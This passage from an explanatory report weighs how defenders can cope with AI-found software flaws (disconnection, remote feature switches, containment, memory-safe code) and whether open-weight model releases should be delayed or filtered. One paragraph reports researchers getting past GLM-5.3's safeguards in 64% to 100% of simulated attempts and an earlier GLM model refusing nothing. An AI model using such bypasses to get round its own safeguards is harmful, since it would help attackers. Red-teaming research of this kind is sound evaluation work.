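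The first such window closed on 4 November with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters. Two days earlier, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

Industrial devices usually aren't patched before attackers get better tools, even when the manufacturer responds promptly, because the operator can't stop the machine to install the update. If the manufacturer no longer exists, there is no limit on how long a fix could take. The only realistic protection in the meantime is to disconnect the device or restrict access to it, which the operator can do within days.

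### Defences that don't wait for a patch

Britain's NCSC advises removing systems from the internet, which an organisation can often do in an afternoon. In Faghani's model, this reduces the amount of code that outsiders can reach. It doesn't help a shop whose website has to be public, or stop an attacker who gets in through an employee's email. But it should usually come first, because no other measure protects as quickly at as little cost.

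Some software makers can also turn off a vulnerable feature remotely. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, explains that testing and delivering an emergency patch usually takes longer than writing it, because a bad update can leave a phone unable to start or to receive a corrected version. A remote switch avoids much of this delay because the maker can test the product with the feature off before an emergency. Apple used one in 2019 to disable group calls in FaceTime after a serious flaw became public. In the image library example, the phone maker could switch off one rare image format while the volunteers prepare a patch. This works only if the maker has already built the switch and users can manage without the feature.

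Containment makes attackers find more flaws. The group that Faris describes needed three, probably because breaking into one part of Chrome doesn't give an attacker control of the whole computer. Having to combine flaws stops less capable attackers more reliably than it stops states, and AI may help more people do it. Containment still gives defenders a second chance to notice a break-in, and companies can add some of it within a window by separating their networks.

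Switching to memory-safe code takes longer to show results but reduces the number of flaws that developers add. Most of Chrome is still written in C++, which isn't memory-safe. Google is rewriting the parts with the most flaws, including the code that decodes images, in Rust, a memory-safe language. It is also adding protections to the remaining C++ code, but expects the gains from these to shrink within a few years. Rust doesn't prevent every kind of flaw, because some, such as a faulty login check, don't involve memory.

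Google also scans each change to Chrome with AI before accepting it, because developers change the program too quickly for occasional full scans to keep up. In the model, this reduces η, which determines whether a backlog ever disappears. Scanning changes probably does more for a project's long-term safety than searching its old code again.

Removing old systems has the most lasting effect, since it removes both their known and unknown flaws. It is also expensive and takes years, so it can't be the main answer to a model that arrives next spring. The cost of AI scanning makes removal more attractive, because an organisation with fewer systems has less to scan as well as less to patch. *Tipping the Scales*, a report on AI and cyber defence, points out that the strongest AI tools may become too expensive for defenders to use on everything they own, while attackers can choose one part to attack.

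### Delaying or filtering open-weight models

If repairs can't become fast enough, another option is to lengthen the window for making them. Lawfare argues that restricting access to a closed model can give defenders valuable time, and the same idea could apply to open-weight models. A developer could offer a new model to defenders first and release the parameters later, or remove some of the model's hacking ability before release.

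When Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks, it also limited the model's most sensitive functions at first to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. At the rate maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported, they would complete about 45 patches in two weeks, while Anthropic would send about 300 more reports. A delay of that length can help a few important companies fix a few serious flaws, but makes no visible difference to a backlog of thousands. Six months would allow nearly 600 patches at the same rate, and also give organisations time to install them.

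The main argument for delay is that nobody can reverse an open-weight release, as AISI notes. A model's safeguards may also be weak from the start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same methods all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the non-profit SaferAI had also found that the previous GLM model refused nothing.

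Opponents answer that delay harms defenders too. Small companies and volunteers may have no other strong model they can afford, inspect and keep. A longer delay also leaves more power with the few companies that have the best closed models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's report on the dispute over GLM-5.3 (2026).

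There is also little evidence of actual harm so far. By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. The lack of linked attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

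Commercial interests complicate the debate over open-weight models. Lawfare relays a claim from a source described as close to the Trump administration that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby to ban these models. Supporters of open models, such as NVIDIA, also have commercial interests.

A delay would also need the cooperation of developers in several countries. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a two-week pause by Z.ai would achieve little if Moonshot or DeepSeek released a similar model in the meantime. An American ban might stop companies from using these models openly, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading them. The US government, however, excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing and wants the world to adopt American ones, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*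 (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the Five Eyes cyber agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

Moonshot's filter undid only about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at writing exploits. A stricter filter would have to remove more of the general programming knowledge that defenders need to write patches. Filtering could still be worthwhile for a narrow skill with little defensive use, if developers can find one.

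Delaying a model's release by several weeks or months is easier to justify than a ban, provided that maintainers and other defenders can use the model in the meantime. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* proposes giving defenders such early access to powerful models. The benefit depends on how many more flaws they can fix before the release. Without more engineers to write and test patches, maintainers would mostly find more flaws without being able to fix them in time.
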